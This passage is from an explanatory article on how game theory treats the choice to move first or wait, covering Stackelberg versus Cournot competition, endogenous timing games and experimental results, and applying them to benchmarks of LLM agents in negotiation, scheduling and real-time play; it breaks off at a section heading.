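# How AI agents choose whether to move first or wait

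## What does it mean for an agent to choose when to move?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Its models, called games, list the players, the actions each can take, and the payoff each gets from every combination of actions. A game also has an order of play. In a simultaneous game, such as rock-paper-scissors, players choose without knowing the others' choices. In a sequential game, such as chess, later players see earlier moves before they act.

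Textbook models usually take the order of moves as given, but in practice the players often choose it themselves. A firm can publish its price today or wait until a rival has published, and a buyer can name a price or ask the seller to name one. Economists call this endogenous timing. It now also arises for LLM agents, which are large language models that act in an environment through messages, offers or tool calls.

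### Two games in which the order decides who wins

In matching pennies, Ann and Ben each put down a coin. Ann wins a point from Ben if the two faces match, and Ben wins a point from Ann if they differ. The first number in each cell is Ann's payoff and the second is Ben's.

| | Ben: heads | Ben: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Ann: tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

A player's best reply is the action with the highest payoff given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which every choice is a best reply to the rest, so no player gains by changing alone. No cell of this table is an equilibrium, because the loser would always do better by turning their coin over. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses heads or tails at random with equal probability and has an expected payoff of zero.

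Now suppose Ann must put her coin down first, face up. We can solve this game by backward induction, which means working from the last move to the first. Ben will answer heads with tails and tails with heads, so Ann loses a point whatever she does. If Ben goes first, he loses the point instead. The player who acts first is called the leader, and the player who acts after seeing that move is called the follower. This game has a second-mover advantage, which means that a player earns more by following than by leading.

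Battle of the sexes, which R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa introduced in 1957, reverses this. Ann wants to spend the evening at the ballet and Ben at a boxing match, but both would rather be together than apart. *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) includes the payoffs below, like those above, in its test games for language models.

| | Ben: ballet | Ben: boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: ballet | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
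| Ann: boxing | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If they choose simultaneously, there are two equilibria in which they meet, and the rules don't determine which one they reach. In a third equilibrium, each chooses at random, going to their own favourite with probability 2/3, so they miss each other five times in nine and each earn only 2/3 of a point on average. If Ann leads, Ben does best by joining her at whichever venue she chooses, so she picks the ballet and earns 2. If Ben leads, he picks boxing and earns 2. Each player therefore has a first-mover advantage, meaning they earn more by leading than by following. The follower still gets 1, which is more than the 2/3 from choosing at random, so a settled order can help the second player too.

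As follower, Ben cannot credibly threaten to go to the boxing whatever Ann does. Once she is at the theatre, he gets 1 by joining her and 0 by staying away, and she can work that out beforehand. The threat does support a Nash equilibrium, because if Ann believed it she would go to the boxing too, and neither would then want to change, but backward induction rules that equilibrium out. To make the threat credible, Ben would have to commit to the boxing before Ann chooses, which amounts to moving first. Firms face the same contrast between leading and following, depending on whether they compete through quantities or prices.

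### What an early move does

An early move usually both binds the player who makes it and gives the other players information, but it can do one without the other. If Ann buys a non-refundable ballet ticket and tells nobody, she has bound herself, yet Ben chooses exactly as he would have in the simultaneous game. She might instead text him that she is going to the ballet while still free to go elsewhere, and he would have to decide whether to believe her. Game theorists call an action or promise a commitment only if its maker cannot take it back and others can observe it.

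*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example in which a leader earns an extra point solely because it cannot change its move. The leader chooses top or bottom, and a follower chooses left or right. Top earns the leader 2 points if the follower goes left and 4 if the follower goes right; bottom earns it 1 and 3. The follower earns a point for answering top with left or bottom with right, and otherwise nothing. If both move at once, the leader picks top, which is better for it whatever the follower does, so the follower goes left and the leader earns 2. If the leader first plays bottom, visibly and irrevocably, the follower goes right and the leader earns 3. The leader would then earn 4 by switching to top, but if it could switch, the follower would foresee this and go left, and the leader would earn only 2.

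A leader can do better still by committing to a random mix. If it plays top half the time, the follower is indifferent, and the leader averages 3.5 if the follower goes right. Garrido-Merchán overstates the role of randomising by crediting it with the whole gain, since committing to always playing bottom already gives the leader 3.

In matching pennies, moving first hurts the leader because the follower sees her choice. Suppose instead that Ann commits to tossing her coin, and Ben knows this but must choose before he sees how it lands. Her expected payoff is still zero, as in simultaneous play. In any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a leader who can commit to the right random mix of moves loses nothing by going first.

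In the sense that matters here, the order of moves depends more on what each agent knows when it decides than on clock time. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2020) describes a game by what each player knows when deciding, with no time axis. The follower is the player whose information may include the leader's decision. The usual game tree is more awkward for simultaneous moves, because the modeller must arbitrarily put one player first. In experiments on LLM agents, a log showing that one agent sent its message two seconds before another does not establish that the first agent led. The first agent led only if its message reached the second agent before the second settled on its action.

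Early moves can also expose what the mover knows or wants. The negotiation benchmark *TERMS-Bench* (2026) pits a language model against a programmed counterpart with a reservation price, the worst price at which it would still agree. The benchmark randomises how harsh the counterpart's first offer is, because otherwise the model could nearly have calculated the reservation price from that offer alone. *CalBench* (2026), a test in which agents arrange meetings while keeping their calendars private, measures this exposure directly. Across all the models tested, the agent that spoke first scored 4.71 on the benchmark's measure of excess privacy loss, against 3.78 for those that spoke later. The costs of the schedules they reached were almost identical, at 1.84 and 1.86, so the first speaker gave up more privacy without getting a measurably better schedule.

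### What waiting does

Waiting lets a player learn, but it uses up time or opportunity. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) describes a game of the same name, built on the Minecraft engine, in which waiting has both effects. Four agents each vote for one of four rooms. Three rooms hold food, worth 2 points to an agent alone in the room, 1 point each to two agents that share it, and nothing to three or more. An agent that chooses the fourth room loses a point. Every vote is a commitment because it is final and the game announces it to everyone at once. The agents are told in their instructions that they may wait and watch where the others go. An agent that waits can avoid a crowded room, but it may find the good rooms already taken, and it loses a point if it never gets a vote in.

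A player can learn from waiting even when nothing happens. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (Yang, Gudavalli and Hu, 2026) uses a version of the card game *The Mind*, in which two partners must lay their numbered cards in ascending order without communicating. You would expect a partner with a low card to play it soon, so each second of silence makes it more likely that your partner's lowest card is higher than yours. Your partner makes the same inference from your silence, so by waiting you also signal that your own lowest card is probably high.

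Strategic waiting means delaying an action to gain from what others do or reveal in the meantime. An agent that is merely slow may get the same benefits, but it is not waiting strategically because it did not delay to get them.

When players can choose when to move, waiting becomes one of their actions, and the rules must specify what happens if everyone waits. In matching pennies with visible coins, neither Ann nor Ben wants to go first. They could wait forever if there is no deadline or penalty for delay. If there is a deadline, they may both move at the last moment and so play the simultaneous game.

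### Where an LLM agent gets to choose

A language model runs only when other software calls it. That software assembles a prompt, sends it to the model, reads the reply and carries out any action it contains. Whether the agent has any control over timing depends on the software's design.

In most experiments the software fixes the turn order. It calls one agent, lets it reason for as long as it needs, and then calls the next. *TERMS-Bench* assigns the opening offer to the model in exactly half of the episodes and to the counterpart in the rest. A model told to open cannot accept, because there is no offer yet. It may be able to open vaguely or with an extreme price, but it cannot decline to go first.

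Much of the published evidence on "first-mover advantage" in language models comes from designs of this kind. *Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games* (2025) defines the term as a model's average score when it moved first minus its average score when it moved second. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) tested GPT and Gemini models and found that the average price was lower when the buyer made the first offer than when the seller did. The paper describes this as a possible first-mover advantage for the buyer.

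Such numbers measure the advantage of a position in the turn order, and may not reflect anything about the model that holds it. *LLMs as Agentic Cooperative Players in Multiplayer UNO* (2025) reports 10,000 baseline games of the card game UNO between programs that played at random, and the player who went first still won more often. Since neither program was reasoning, the advantage came from the rules. Assigning the order does have a benefit, because a difference between first and second movers then cannot come from bolder agents volunteering to go first. But the results show only how moving first affects the outcome, and leave open whether the agent would have chosen to do it.

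A smaller group of experiments gives the agent a real choice of timing, because it can either act or explicitly wait or pass. In *Time to Talk*, Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025) put an agent built on Llama 3.1 8B into group chats with people playing Mafia, a game of hidden roles, and had the software repeatedly prompt it to either send a message or wait. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) has agents choose between "attack" and "do nothing" in each of up to ten periods, and records when the first attack comes. The agents choose simultaneously within a period, but any of them can attack early or hold back.

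Even so, the option to wait does not always give an agent a choice between leading and following. In *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026), agents answer "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow" at each of 20 steps, and those that last until the end earn a reward of 2. This tests patience, since an agent can benefit from waiting without learning anything from the others. The software can also influence the decision. The Mafia agent was prompted to talk more whenever it had sent less than its proportional share of the messages, and to hold back when it had sent more. When Yang and colleagues asked text-only models to wait or play at simulated steps of one second, half a second or a quarter of a second, the total waiting time changed with the size of the step. Some of the models seem to have based their decisions on the number of times they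 had been asked instead of the simulated time that had passed.

The last arrangement is real-time play, in which the world does not stop while the model reasons. In the games in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025), time is measured in tokens, the word fragments a model generates, and the world advances after every 4,000 to 32,000 of them. If the model hasn't produced a valid action by then, the software supplies a default, such as standing still. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) records a null action in the same situation. An agent that is still thinking therefore passes its turn, whether or not it meant to. This makes thinking a form of waiting. It has the usual drawback of waiting, but it brings the usual benefit only if new observations reach the model before it commits to an action.

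Real-time play lets an agent choose when to move, but not every delay is a choice. The agent must be able to cut its reasoning short when speed matters, and Schneider and colleagues argue that current agents are bad at this because they learned in environments that always paused until they acted. Four Bridges shows how hard it is to tell from outside whether a delay was chosen. In runs from August to October 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra typically completed a turn in 2.4 seconds and used 13 turns per game, while Grok 4.6 took 8.7 seconds and used 4. Grok's proposals would tend to arrive later even if it were not trying to follow another agent. Casey and colleagues note that separating speed from strategic disposition would require comparing individual runs of the same model.

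## When does it pay to lead, and when to follow?

Whether an agent should move first depends on how the other player will respond. Economists have studied this most closely in duopolies, markets with two sellers. The theory below assumes complete information: both sellers know the demand and each other's costs, so neither waits to learn about the market.

### Quantities and prices

Suppose Ann and Ben bottle identical spring water at no cost, and the price of a crate is 12 minus the total number of crates they bring to market. Ann earns the most if she subtracts Ben's quantity from 12 and brings half of the result. If they choose simultaneously, each brings 4 crates, the price is 4, and each earns 16. Economists call this the Cournot equilibrium.

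If Ann leads, she knows Ben will bring half of the room she leaves, so she does best with 6 crates. Ben then brings 3, the price falls to 3, and Ann earns 18 while Ben earns 9. This sequential version is called Stackelberg competition, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed it in 1934. Ann gains only because she cannot change her mind. Once Ben has settled on 3 crates, she would rather bring 4.5 and earn 20.25.

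Now suppose the two waters taste different, so a higher price loses some customers but not all. Ann and Ben each sell 12 crates, minus twice their own price, plus the other's price. Each one's best reply is to charge 3 plus a quarter of the other's price. If they choose simultaneously, each charges 4 and earns 32. If Ann leads, she charges about 4.29, because she knows Ben will raise his price a little in response. He charges about 4.07. Ann earns about 32.14 and Ben about 33.15, so this time the follower does better.

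In the quantity market, a seller does best to choose a smaller quantity when the other chooses a larger one, so quantities are strategic substitutes. In the price market, a seller does best to cut their price when the other does, so prices are strategic complements. Esther Gal-Or showed in 1985 that, under standard conditions, identical players do better by leading when their actions are substitutes and by following when they are complements.

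Van Damme and Hurkens (2001) give a short argument for the price case in *Endogenous Price Leadership*. If Ben matched Ann's price of 4.29, each would earn about 33.06. Ben can earn more by undercutting her, so he chooses 4.07, which takes sales from her.

Even so, Ann earns slightly more by leading than she would if she and Ben moved at the same time. This gain is called the value of commitment, and it is positive in both markets, although only the quantity market has a first-mover advantage. Ann can therefore want to commit to a price if Ben won't, but still prefer that he commit first.

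*Endogenous timing game with non-monotonic reaction functions* (2010) extends the analysis to games that fit neither category, such as contests, where a player's best reply may rise with the rival's action over part of the range and fall over the rest.

### Choosing a time before choosing an action

If the players choose the order themselves, they may end up with one that neither wants. *Endogenous Timing in Duopoly Games* (Hamilton and Slutsky, 1988; final version published 1990) proposed two games for studying this choice. In the first, called observable delay, each player announces whether they will act early or late. After seeing each other's announcements, they choose their actions in the announced order, or simultaneously if both picked the same period.

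In the quantity market, the choice of period has these payoffs, with Ann's first:

| | Ben: early | Ben: late |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: early | 16, 16 | 18, 9 |
| Ann: late | 9, 18 | 16, 16 |

Acting early is better for Ann whatever Ben does. If he acts late, she earns 18 instead of 16, and if he acts early, she earns 16 instead of 9. The same is true for Ben, so both act early. Neither leads, and each earns 16 despite the first-mover advantage.

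The price market gives a different result:

| | Ben: early | Ben: late |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: early | 32, 32 | 32.14, 33.15 |
| Ann: late | 33.15, 32.14 | 32, 32 |

In two equilibria, one player leads and the other follows, and each player prefers the one in which the other leads. In a third, both choose their period at random. Ann gains 0.14 by acting early if Ben acts late, but loses 1.15 if he acts early too, so she is indifferent between acting early and waiting when Ben acts early about 11% of the time. By symmetry, Ann also acts early about 11% of the time. Both therefore wait about 79% of the time, and one leads while the other follows about 20% of the time.

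Each then earns about 32.13 on average, slightly less than the 32.14 a leader earns. Both agents, even the one who had to lead, would therefore gain from a rule that assigned the roles. Without such a rule, both usually wait, because following is worth so much more than leading.

McAdams, in *Endogenous Timing of Moves in 2x2 Games*, analyses every game with two players, two actions each and a single Nash equilibrium, assuming that each player strictly ranks the four outcomes. In games like matching pennies, where each player can secure one of their two best outcomes by replying to the other, both choose to act late. They therefore move simultaneously and randomise, as they would if they couldn't choose when to move. McAdams calls a player dependent if their two best outcomes both require the same action from the opponent. In some other games with no equilibrium in fixed actions, only one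 player is dependent, and that player leads.

Observable delay requires players to commit to when they will move before they commit to an action. This is sometimes realistic. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (Stańczak and Struski, 2026) gives the examples of retailers that schedule price changes in advance and manufacturers that book crews for maintenance shutdowns. Often, though, a player can't commit to moving first without also committing to an action.

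### Committing by acting

Hamilton and Slutsky's second game, action commitment, covers this case. In the first period, each player either commits to an action or waits, without knowing the other's choice. A player who waits sees what the other did and then acts in the second period. If both wait, they act simultaneously. Most settings where an LLM agent can act or wait, including the voting game Four Bridges, are closer to this game than to observable delay, because the agent leads by acting and cannot first announce when it will act.

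Leading is risky because both players may try it. If Ann and Ben each commit to 6 crates, the price falls to zero and they earn nothing. The quantity market has three equilibria without randomising: Ann leads, Ben leads, or both commit to the Cournot quantity of 4 in the first period. Hamilton and Slutsky discount the last one because waiting is never worse than committing to 4 and is sometimes better. If Ben waits, Ann gets 16 whether she waits or commits to 4. If he commits to some other quantity, waiting lets her choose the best reply to it.

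The theory thus makes opposite predictions for the two timing games. When Ann and Ben announce their periods, both act early and neither leads. When they can move first only by committing to a quantity, one should lead and the other follow, but the theory doesn't predict which of them will lead.

McAdams uses two American research agencies to show why this detail matters. The Department of Energy (DoE) and the defence research agency DARPA each fund either batteries or solar power. The table ranks each agency's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), listing the DoE's rank first.

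| | DARPA: batteries | DARPA: solar |
|---|---|---|
| DoE: batteries | 2, 4 | 4, 3 |
| DoE: solar | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |

The DoE prefers funding batteries to funding solar whatever DARPA does, and DARPA wants to fund the same project as the DoE. If they choose at the same time, both fund batteries. If the DoE could lead, it would fund solar and DARPA would follow, which is better for the DoE and worse for DARPA. When the agencies choose their periods in advance, DARPA can prevent this by requesting its money now, which forces it to commit to a project before it can react to the DoE. If they can't choose their periods in advance, there is a second equilibrium in which the DoE funds solar early and DARPA waits and copies it. DARPA is worse off in this equilibrium because the DoE expects it to still be able to respond.

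### Which player ends up leading

When Ann and Ben are identical, their payoffs don't determine which of them will lead. Van Damme and Hurkens therefore consider sellers with different costs and ask which equilibrium is less risky. They use risk dominance, a criterion that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed in 1988 for players who don't know which of two equilibria to expect.

The risk-dominant equilibrium is simple to calculate when two players have only two options each. For each equilibrium, you work out what each player would lose by departing from it alone, then multiply the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant.

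Suppose that in the same quantity market, Ben now pays 1 per crate while Ann still pays nothing. Each can either commit to their leader quantity, which is 6.5 crates for Ann and 5 for Ben, or wait. In the equilibrium where Ann leads, she would lose 2.35 by waiting instead, and Ben would lose 7.56 by committing as well. The product of these losses is 17.75. In the equilibrium where Ben leads, he would lose 1.39 by waiting and Ann would lose 9 by committing, so the product is 12.5. The first product is larger, so the equilibrium in which Ann leads is risk-dominant. Ann would lose more than Ben if both committed, compared with following, but her larger gain from leading outweighs this.

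Real sellers can choose any quantity, so this shortcut may misrepresent their risks. In *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership* (1996), van Damme and Hurkens solve the full action-commitment game and find that the low-cost seller still leads. They use Harsanyi and Selten's tracing procedure, which models how players might reason from uncertainty to an equilibrium. Each player starts with a guess about what the other will do. The procedure gradually replaces that guess with the other player's actual plan, and each player switches plans whenever a different one becomes better.

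In the price market, van Damme and Hurkens find that each seller at first expects the other to commit to a price, so both plan to wait. As each gives more weight to the other's plan to wait, committing becomes more attractive. The low-cost seller is the first to switch, partly because it gains less from following than its rival does. It therefore leads in both markets, although leading is the better role only when sellers choose quantities, and following is better when they set prices. If the difference in costs is small, the high-cost seller earns more as the price follower than the low-cost seller does as the leader.

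For prices, the two-option shortcut wrongly predicts that the high-cost seller will lead. It lets each seller only commit to its leader price or wait, so a seller cannot take the safer option of committing to the lower price it would have charged as follower. When van Damme and Hurkens add that option, the low-cost seller leads again. An experiment that lets agents choose only between "lead" and "wait" could likewise change who leads by removing cautious ways of leading.

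Garrido-Merchán notes that programs that learn independently, with some randomness in their choices, tend to settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium even when another would give everyone a higher payoff. The evidence from people is less favourable to risk dominance. Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2006), in *Endogenous timing in duopoly*, report that players in an earlier experiment with unequal costs, based on van Damme and Hurkens's model, still moved simultaneously more often than in any other order.

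In *Electoral competition with endogenous leadership*, Schmidt, Karp and Streekstra (2025) study a different setting, an election, and predict without using risk dominance that the stronger player will lead. Two candidates each choose a policy and when to announce it. They may differ in their general appeal to voters and in their competence, the probability that they would carry out the policy if elected. A candidate who is stronger on both counts can win for certain by copying the weaker one's platform, so the weaker candidate wants to avoid announcing first.

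If the two candidates had to announce simultaneously, both would generally have to randomise, as in matching pennies, so each would rather wait a moment to see what the other picked. The model also gives both candidates a preference for announcing early, so the only reason to wait is the chance to follow. In the only equilibrium, the stronger candidate leads and the weaker one follows immediately. The weaker candidate gains more from following but is still less likely to win.

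This result depends on the follower being able to respond without delay. Schmidt and colleagues point out that if time came in separate periods and waiting were costly, the follower would prefer to make the same reply in the leader's period, so both would move at once. Physical limits can have a similar effect. A goalkeeper facing a penalty usually can't wait to see where the ball is going, so both the goalkeeper and the kicker have reason to randomise.

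### Whether commitment helps the leader

A leader in matching pennies loses nothing by going first if she can commit to tossing her coin. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) show that committing to a random mix also protects leaders in games where the players' interests are not directly opposed. The leader's set of equilibrium payoffs is at least as good as the set the same player could get in simultaneous play.

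Ann can usually earn at least as much by leading as she would in simultaneous play, because she can commit to the same mix of moves she would have used there. Ben's equilibrium choice is already a best reply to that mix. He may have other best replies that are worse for her, but she can usually adjust the probabilities slightly so that he strictly prefers the one she wants. She may still earn less by leading than she would by following.

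Partial commitment offers less protection. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* studies leaders who can commit only to a set of actions and choose one later, as Ann would if she promised to bring between 5 and 7 crates. If the available sets divide all possible quantities into successive ranges, the leader's payoff is between the Cournot and Stackelberg payoffs. With other collections of sets, the leader can earn less than the lowest Cournot payoff.

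For a commitment to work, the follower must also see it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even slight errors in what the follower sees can eliminate the first-mover advantage. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example, which has the payoffs below. The action names, added here, show how the example resembles the quantity market.

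| | Follower: gives way | Follower: stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: large output | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader: moderate output | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

In simultaneous play, the leader chooses moderate output because it is better whatever the follower does. The follower stands firm, and they each earn 4. If the follower can see the leader's move perfectly, the leader chooses large output, the follower gives way, and the leader earns 5.

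Now suppose the follower misreads the leader's move 1% of the time. If the leader were certain to choose large output, a follower who saw "moderate" should conclude that it had misread the move, and give way anyway. But if the follower always gives way, the leader does better by choosing moderate output and earning 6, so the leader cannot be certain to choose large output in equilibrium. The only equilibrium without randomising is the one from the simultaneous game, in which the leader earns 4. The leader loses its advantage because the follower is already confident about the leader's move and so ignores what it sees.

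Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on excluding random strategies. His example has another equilibrium, in which the leader chooses large output 99% of the time. When the follower sees "moderate", it is equally likely that the leader chose moderate output and that the observation was wrong. About half the time, the follower responds as it would to large output, which makes the leader indifferent between the two outputs. The leader earns about 4.99, almost as much as with perfect observation.

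Turocy finds that an equilibrium of this kind survives as long as observations are correct at least 75% of the time. With small errors there is also a third equilibrium, in which the leader rarely chooses large output. The leader can therefore keep its advantage despite noise, depending on which equilibrium the players expect. Van Damme and Hurkens also show that a selection theory built from earlier work picks the equilibrium close to perfect commitment. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extend part of the reply to games with more players. They show that when the noise is small, at least one outcome of the game with perfect observation remains approximately an equilibrium outcome, except for special combinations of payoffs.

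Observation can also fail because the follower decides not to look. Morgan and Vardy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, find that in many standard games even a small cost of observing the leader reduces the equilibrium payoffs to what they would be if nobody could observe the move. A follower who is sure what the leader has done has no reason to check, and a leader whom nobody checks has no reason to make a move that helps only if others see it. An LLM agent's public commitment may therefore have little effect if other agents must use a tool call or part of their context to read it.

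All of this assumes that the leader has no private information about the market. *First Mover Disadvantages with Private Information* (Gal-Or, 1987) shows that a leader with such information can reveal it by moving and end up worse off than the follower, even when they compete by choosing quantities.

### How people played the timing games

*To commit or not to commit* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 1999; final version 2002) tested action commitment at Humboldt University in Berlin. Thirty students from various fields played 30 rounds as sellers in a quantity market, with a new random opponent each round. They could choose any whole quantity from 3 to 15. If both sellers chose the Cournot quantity of 8, each earned 64 points. A Stackelberg leader would choose 12 and earn 72, while a follower who chose 6 would earn 36.

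Participants committed in the first period in 61% of their decisions, but chose the leader quantity of 12 in only about one in ten of those commitments. The predicted outcome, with one player leading at 12 and the other following at 6, occurred in 24 of 445 markets (5.4%). The equilibrium in which both chose the Cournot quantity occurred in 14.4%. In another, symmetric equilibrium, players randomize, waiting 60% of the time and otherwise committing to 10, but participants waited only 39% of the time and spread their commitments over many quantities.

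Part of the problem was that followers punished leaders who chose high output. A follower who cared only about profit would cut output by about half a unit for every extra unit the leader produced. Followers cut it by only about 0.15 in the first 15 rounds and raised it by about 0.44 in the last 15, moving further from the reply that theory predicts. Players who committed to 12 units earned an average of 32.5 points, less than the 36 that theory predicts for a follower, while those who committed to 8 averaged 59.4.

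An earlier experiment by the same researchers assigned the roles of leader and follower. Its leaders chose an average of 10.19 units, compared with 9.15 for players who chose to commit early, and its followers punished high quantities less severely. The earlier experiment ran for fewer rounds and used pen and paper, so the choice of timing may not explain the whole difference. Still, how players act in an assigned order may be a poor guide to how they would act if they chose the order themselves.

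Huck and colleagues then ran a simpler version in which 40 other participants chose only among 6, 8 and 12 for ten rounds. The predicted leader-follower outcome was just as rare, at 5%, while Cournot outcomes rose to 45%. Clashes between players who both tried to commit fell to 4.5%. So neither the complexity of the original game nor the difficulty of coordinating on a leader can fully explain why the prediction failed. Huck and colleagues conclude that players preferred equal outcomes to unequal ones.

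If that were the whole explanation, observable delay should have worked better, because theory predicts equal outcomes there. Fonseca and colleagues tested observable delay with 70 students at Royal Holloway, University of London, using the same payoffs. Fifty met a new random opponent in each of 30 rounds, and 20 kept the same opponent. Each student announced a period, learned which period the opponent had chosen, and then chose a quantity.

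Theory predicts that everyone will choose the early period. With random opponents, the proportion rose from 57% in the first ten rounds to 72% in the last ten. With fixed opponents it stayed near 50%. The profits in the last ten rounds with random opponents help to explain why so many people waited:

| Order chosen | Predicted profit | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both early | 64 each | 56.2 each |
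| One early, one late | leader 72, follower 36 | leader 48.7, follower 46.3 |
| Both late | 64 each | 55.9 each |

In practice, players earned less by leading than by moving simultaneously. Each player did better to match the timing they expected from the other, which turned what should have been an easy choice into a coordination problem with two solutions, both acting early or both waiting. This happened because followers punished leaders, which they could do at little loss to themselves. If a leader produced 10 units, a follower who produced one unit more than was most profitable gave up 1 point and reduced the leader's payoff by 10.

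This can't fully explain the waiting. In the last ten rounds with random opponents, players who chose the early period still earned more on average (54.4 points against 49.9), although the difference was not statistically significant. Some participants wrote afterwards that they had waited so they could respond to the other player's quantity. They seem to have valued being able to react even though it put them in the weaker position. Fonseca and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that people often postpone decisions even when they will learn nothing new by waiting.

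Among players who kept the same opponent throughout, pairs who both waited produced an average of 7.6 units each and earned 61.9 points in the last ten rounds, while pairs who both acted early produced 9.7 and earned 41.0. Fonseca and colleagues suggest that waiting may have signalled that a player did not intend to exploit the other as leader, which made it easier for both to restrict output. Sellers who meet repeatedly may therefore wait to help keep prices high.

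Players behaved similarly in the two timing games, even though the games' different rules about what counts as moving first lead to opposite predictions. They chose the early period in 62% of decisions in the last ten rounds of Huck and colleagues' main experiment, compared with 72% in the random-opponent version of observable delay. Both sellers chose the Cournot quantity in 14.4% of markets in the main experiment and 16.0% in the observable delay version.

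A dislike of unequal payoffs accounts for much of this, but Fonseca and colleagues note that it cannot explain why people delayed in the action-commitment game. Carvalho and Santos-Pinto (2013), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Behavior in the Action Commitment Game*, offer an explanation based on limited reasoning, in which players differ in how many steps ahead they think. With realistic numbers of steps, their model rules out the Stackelberg equilibria and produces Cournot outcomes, some of them after a delay. It also produces leaders who commit to quantities between the Cournot and Stackelberg levels, as many participants did.

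These explanations imply different behavior in LLM agents. An agent that reasoned further ahead but cared only about its own profit should act more as the theory predicts, while one that had learned human ideas of fairness might still punish leaders. No published study appears to have tested LLM agents in the observable-delay game. A useful test would pair each agent with several kinds of follower and record how much it produces as well as when it moves, since an agent that expects to be punished for leading may have good reason to wait.

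## When is it worth waiting to see what others do?

The sellers in the last section knew everything about their market, so a seller who waited could learn only what the other had chosen. Often the other player also knows something useful. A firm may put off opening in a new country until a rival has decided, because the rival has done its own research and its decision hints at what it found. In the models below, one player's investment never changes what the project is worth to another, and players affect each other only through what they reveal.

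### Two agents with one signal each

Suppose Ann and Ben can each pay 0.6 to invest in a project that will turn out to be worth 1 to both of them or 0 to both, with equal odds. Each has a private signal, good or bad, that is right 70% of the time, and the two signals' errors are independent. Each can invest now or wait, and neither can undo an investment. A payoff that arrives one period later is worth 0.9 times as much.

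If Ann's signal is good, the project succeeds with probability 0.7, so investing now is worth 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.10. If her signal is bad, the probability is 0.3 and she stays out. Seeing Ben invest would raise it only to 0.5, still below 0.6, so a player with a bad signal never invests.

Now suppose Ann has a good signal and knows that Ben will invest at once if his is good too. She can wait and watch him:

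- Ben's signal is also good with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The project then succeeds with probability 0.49 / 0.58, or about 0.845, so Ann follows him and expects to gain 0.245.
- Ben's signal is bad with probability 0.42. It cancels hers, the project is back to even odds, and she stays out.

Waiting is therefore worth 0.58 × 0.245 = 0.142 before discounting and 0.128 after, which is more than the 0.10 Ann expects from investing immediately. The whole gain comes from the second case, where she avoids an investment that would have lost 0.10 on average.

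But Ben can reason the same way, and if both wait, neither learns anything. Ann would then have the same information one period later, when investing is worth only 0.09. She should wait if Ben always acts and act if he always waits, so in the symmetric equilibrium, where both use the same strategy, they must randomise.

Let λ be the probability that a player with a good signal invests at once. If Ann waits, she sees Ben invest with probability 0.58λ, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.142λ, provided she stays out when he does nothing. She is willing to randomise only if acting and waiting are worth the same:

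0.10 = 0.9 × 0.142λ, which gives λ ≈ 0.78.

If Ben does nothing, she stays out. He may have a bad signal, or he may have a good one and also be waiting, so the project's probability of success is 0.58, just below the 0.6 she needs.

When both signals are good, both players invest at once about 61% of the time, and one invests and the other follows about 34% of the time. In the remaining 5%, both wait, each takes the other's hesitation as bad news, and neither ever invests. If they had shared their signals, they would have known the project had an 84% chance of success.

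Even though Ann and Ben can watch each other, each still expects to earn 0.10, the same as if they couldn't. Lecture notes from Ohio State University show that this holds generally in the symmetric equilibrium, because the losses from delay cancel out everything the players gain from watching. If Ann and Ben could agree that she always goes first, she would still earn 0.10, but he would earn 0.128.

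In this example, a player with a good signal acts at once at least 70% of the time, however patient the players are. If Ben acted less often than that, Ann would learn so little from his inaction that she would invest anyway, so she would have no reason to wait. If a payoff next period were worth less than about 70% of the same payoff today, both would act on good signals immediately.

### Larger groups and faster reactions

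This example is a small case of the model in Chamley and Gale's *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (1994), which covers any number of players. In the model, only some players get the opportunity to invest, and more of them get it when conditions are good, so having the opportunity is evidence that conditions are good.

Chamley and Gale find that beyond a certain size, a larger group does not learn faster, because extra players only add to the number who wait. If even a small fixed share of a huge group invested at once, the count would reveal whether investing was worthwhile, and everyone would rather wait to see it. The expected number of early investors therefore has to stay small.

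Suppose thousands of players have signals like Ann's and only those with good signals can invest. When the project is good, about 70% of players have good signals, yet on average only about one invests in the first period, and there is a 39% chance that nobody does. If nobody does, the players conclude that the project is probably bad, and investment stops permanently. If enough players invest early, the rest follow in a surge.

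In a large group of patient players, almost nobody invests in a bad project, because they wait until they are nearly sure. Instead, they err by abandoning good ones. This bias towards too little investment depends on who can invest. The survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) describes a later model by Chamley in which everyone has the option to invest and a direct signal about the project, and the bias disappears.

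Chamley and Gale show that when players can respond to each other very quickly, the game ends almost immediately and investment may collapse. When each period is long, players lose more by waiting, so more of them act on what they know and herding is no longer possible. Software agents that can check on each other every few seconds are closer to the first case. Reacting faster would not by itself help them pool what they know, and might make it harder.

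### Information cascades

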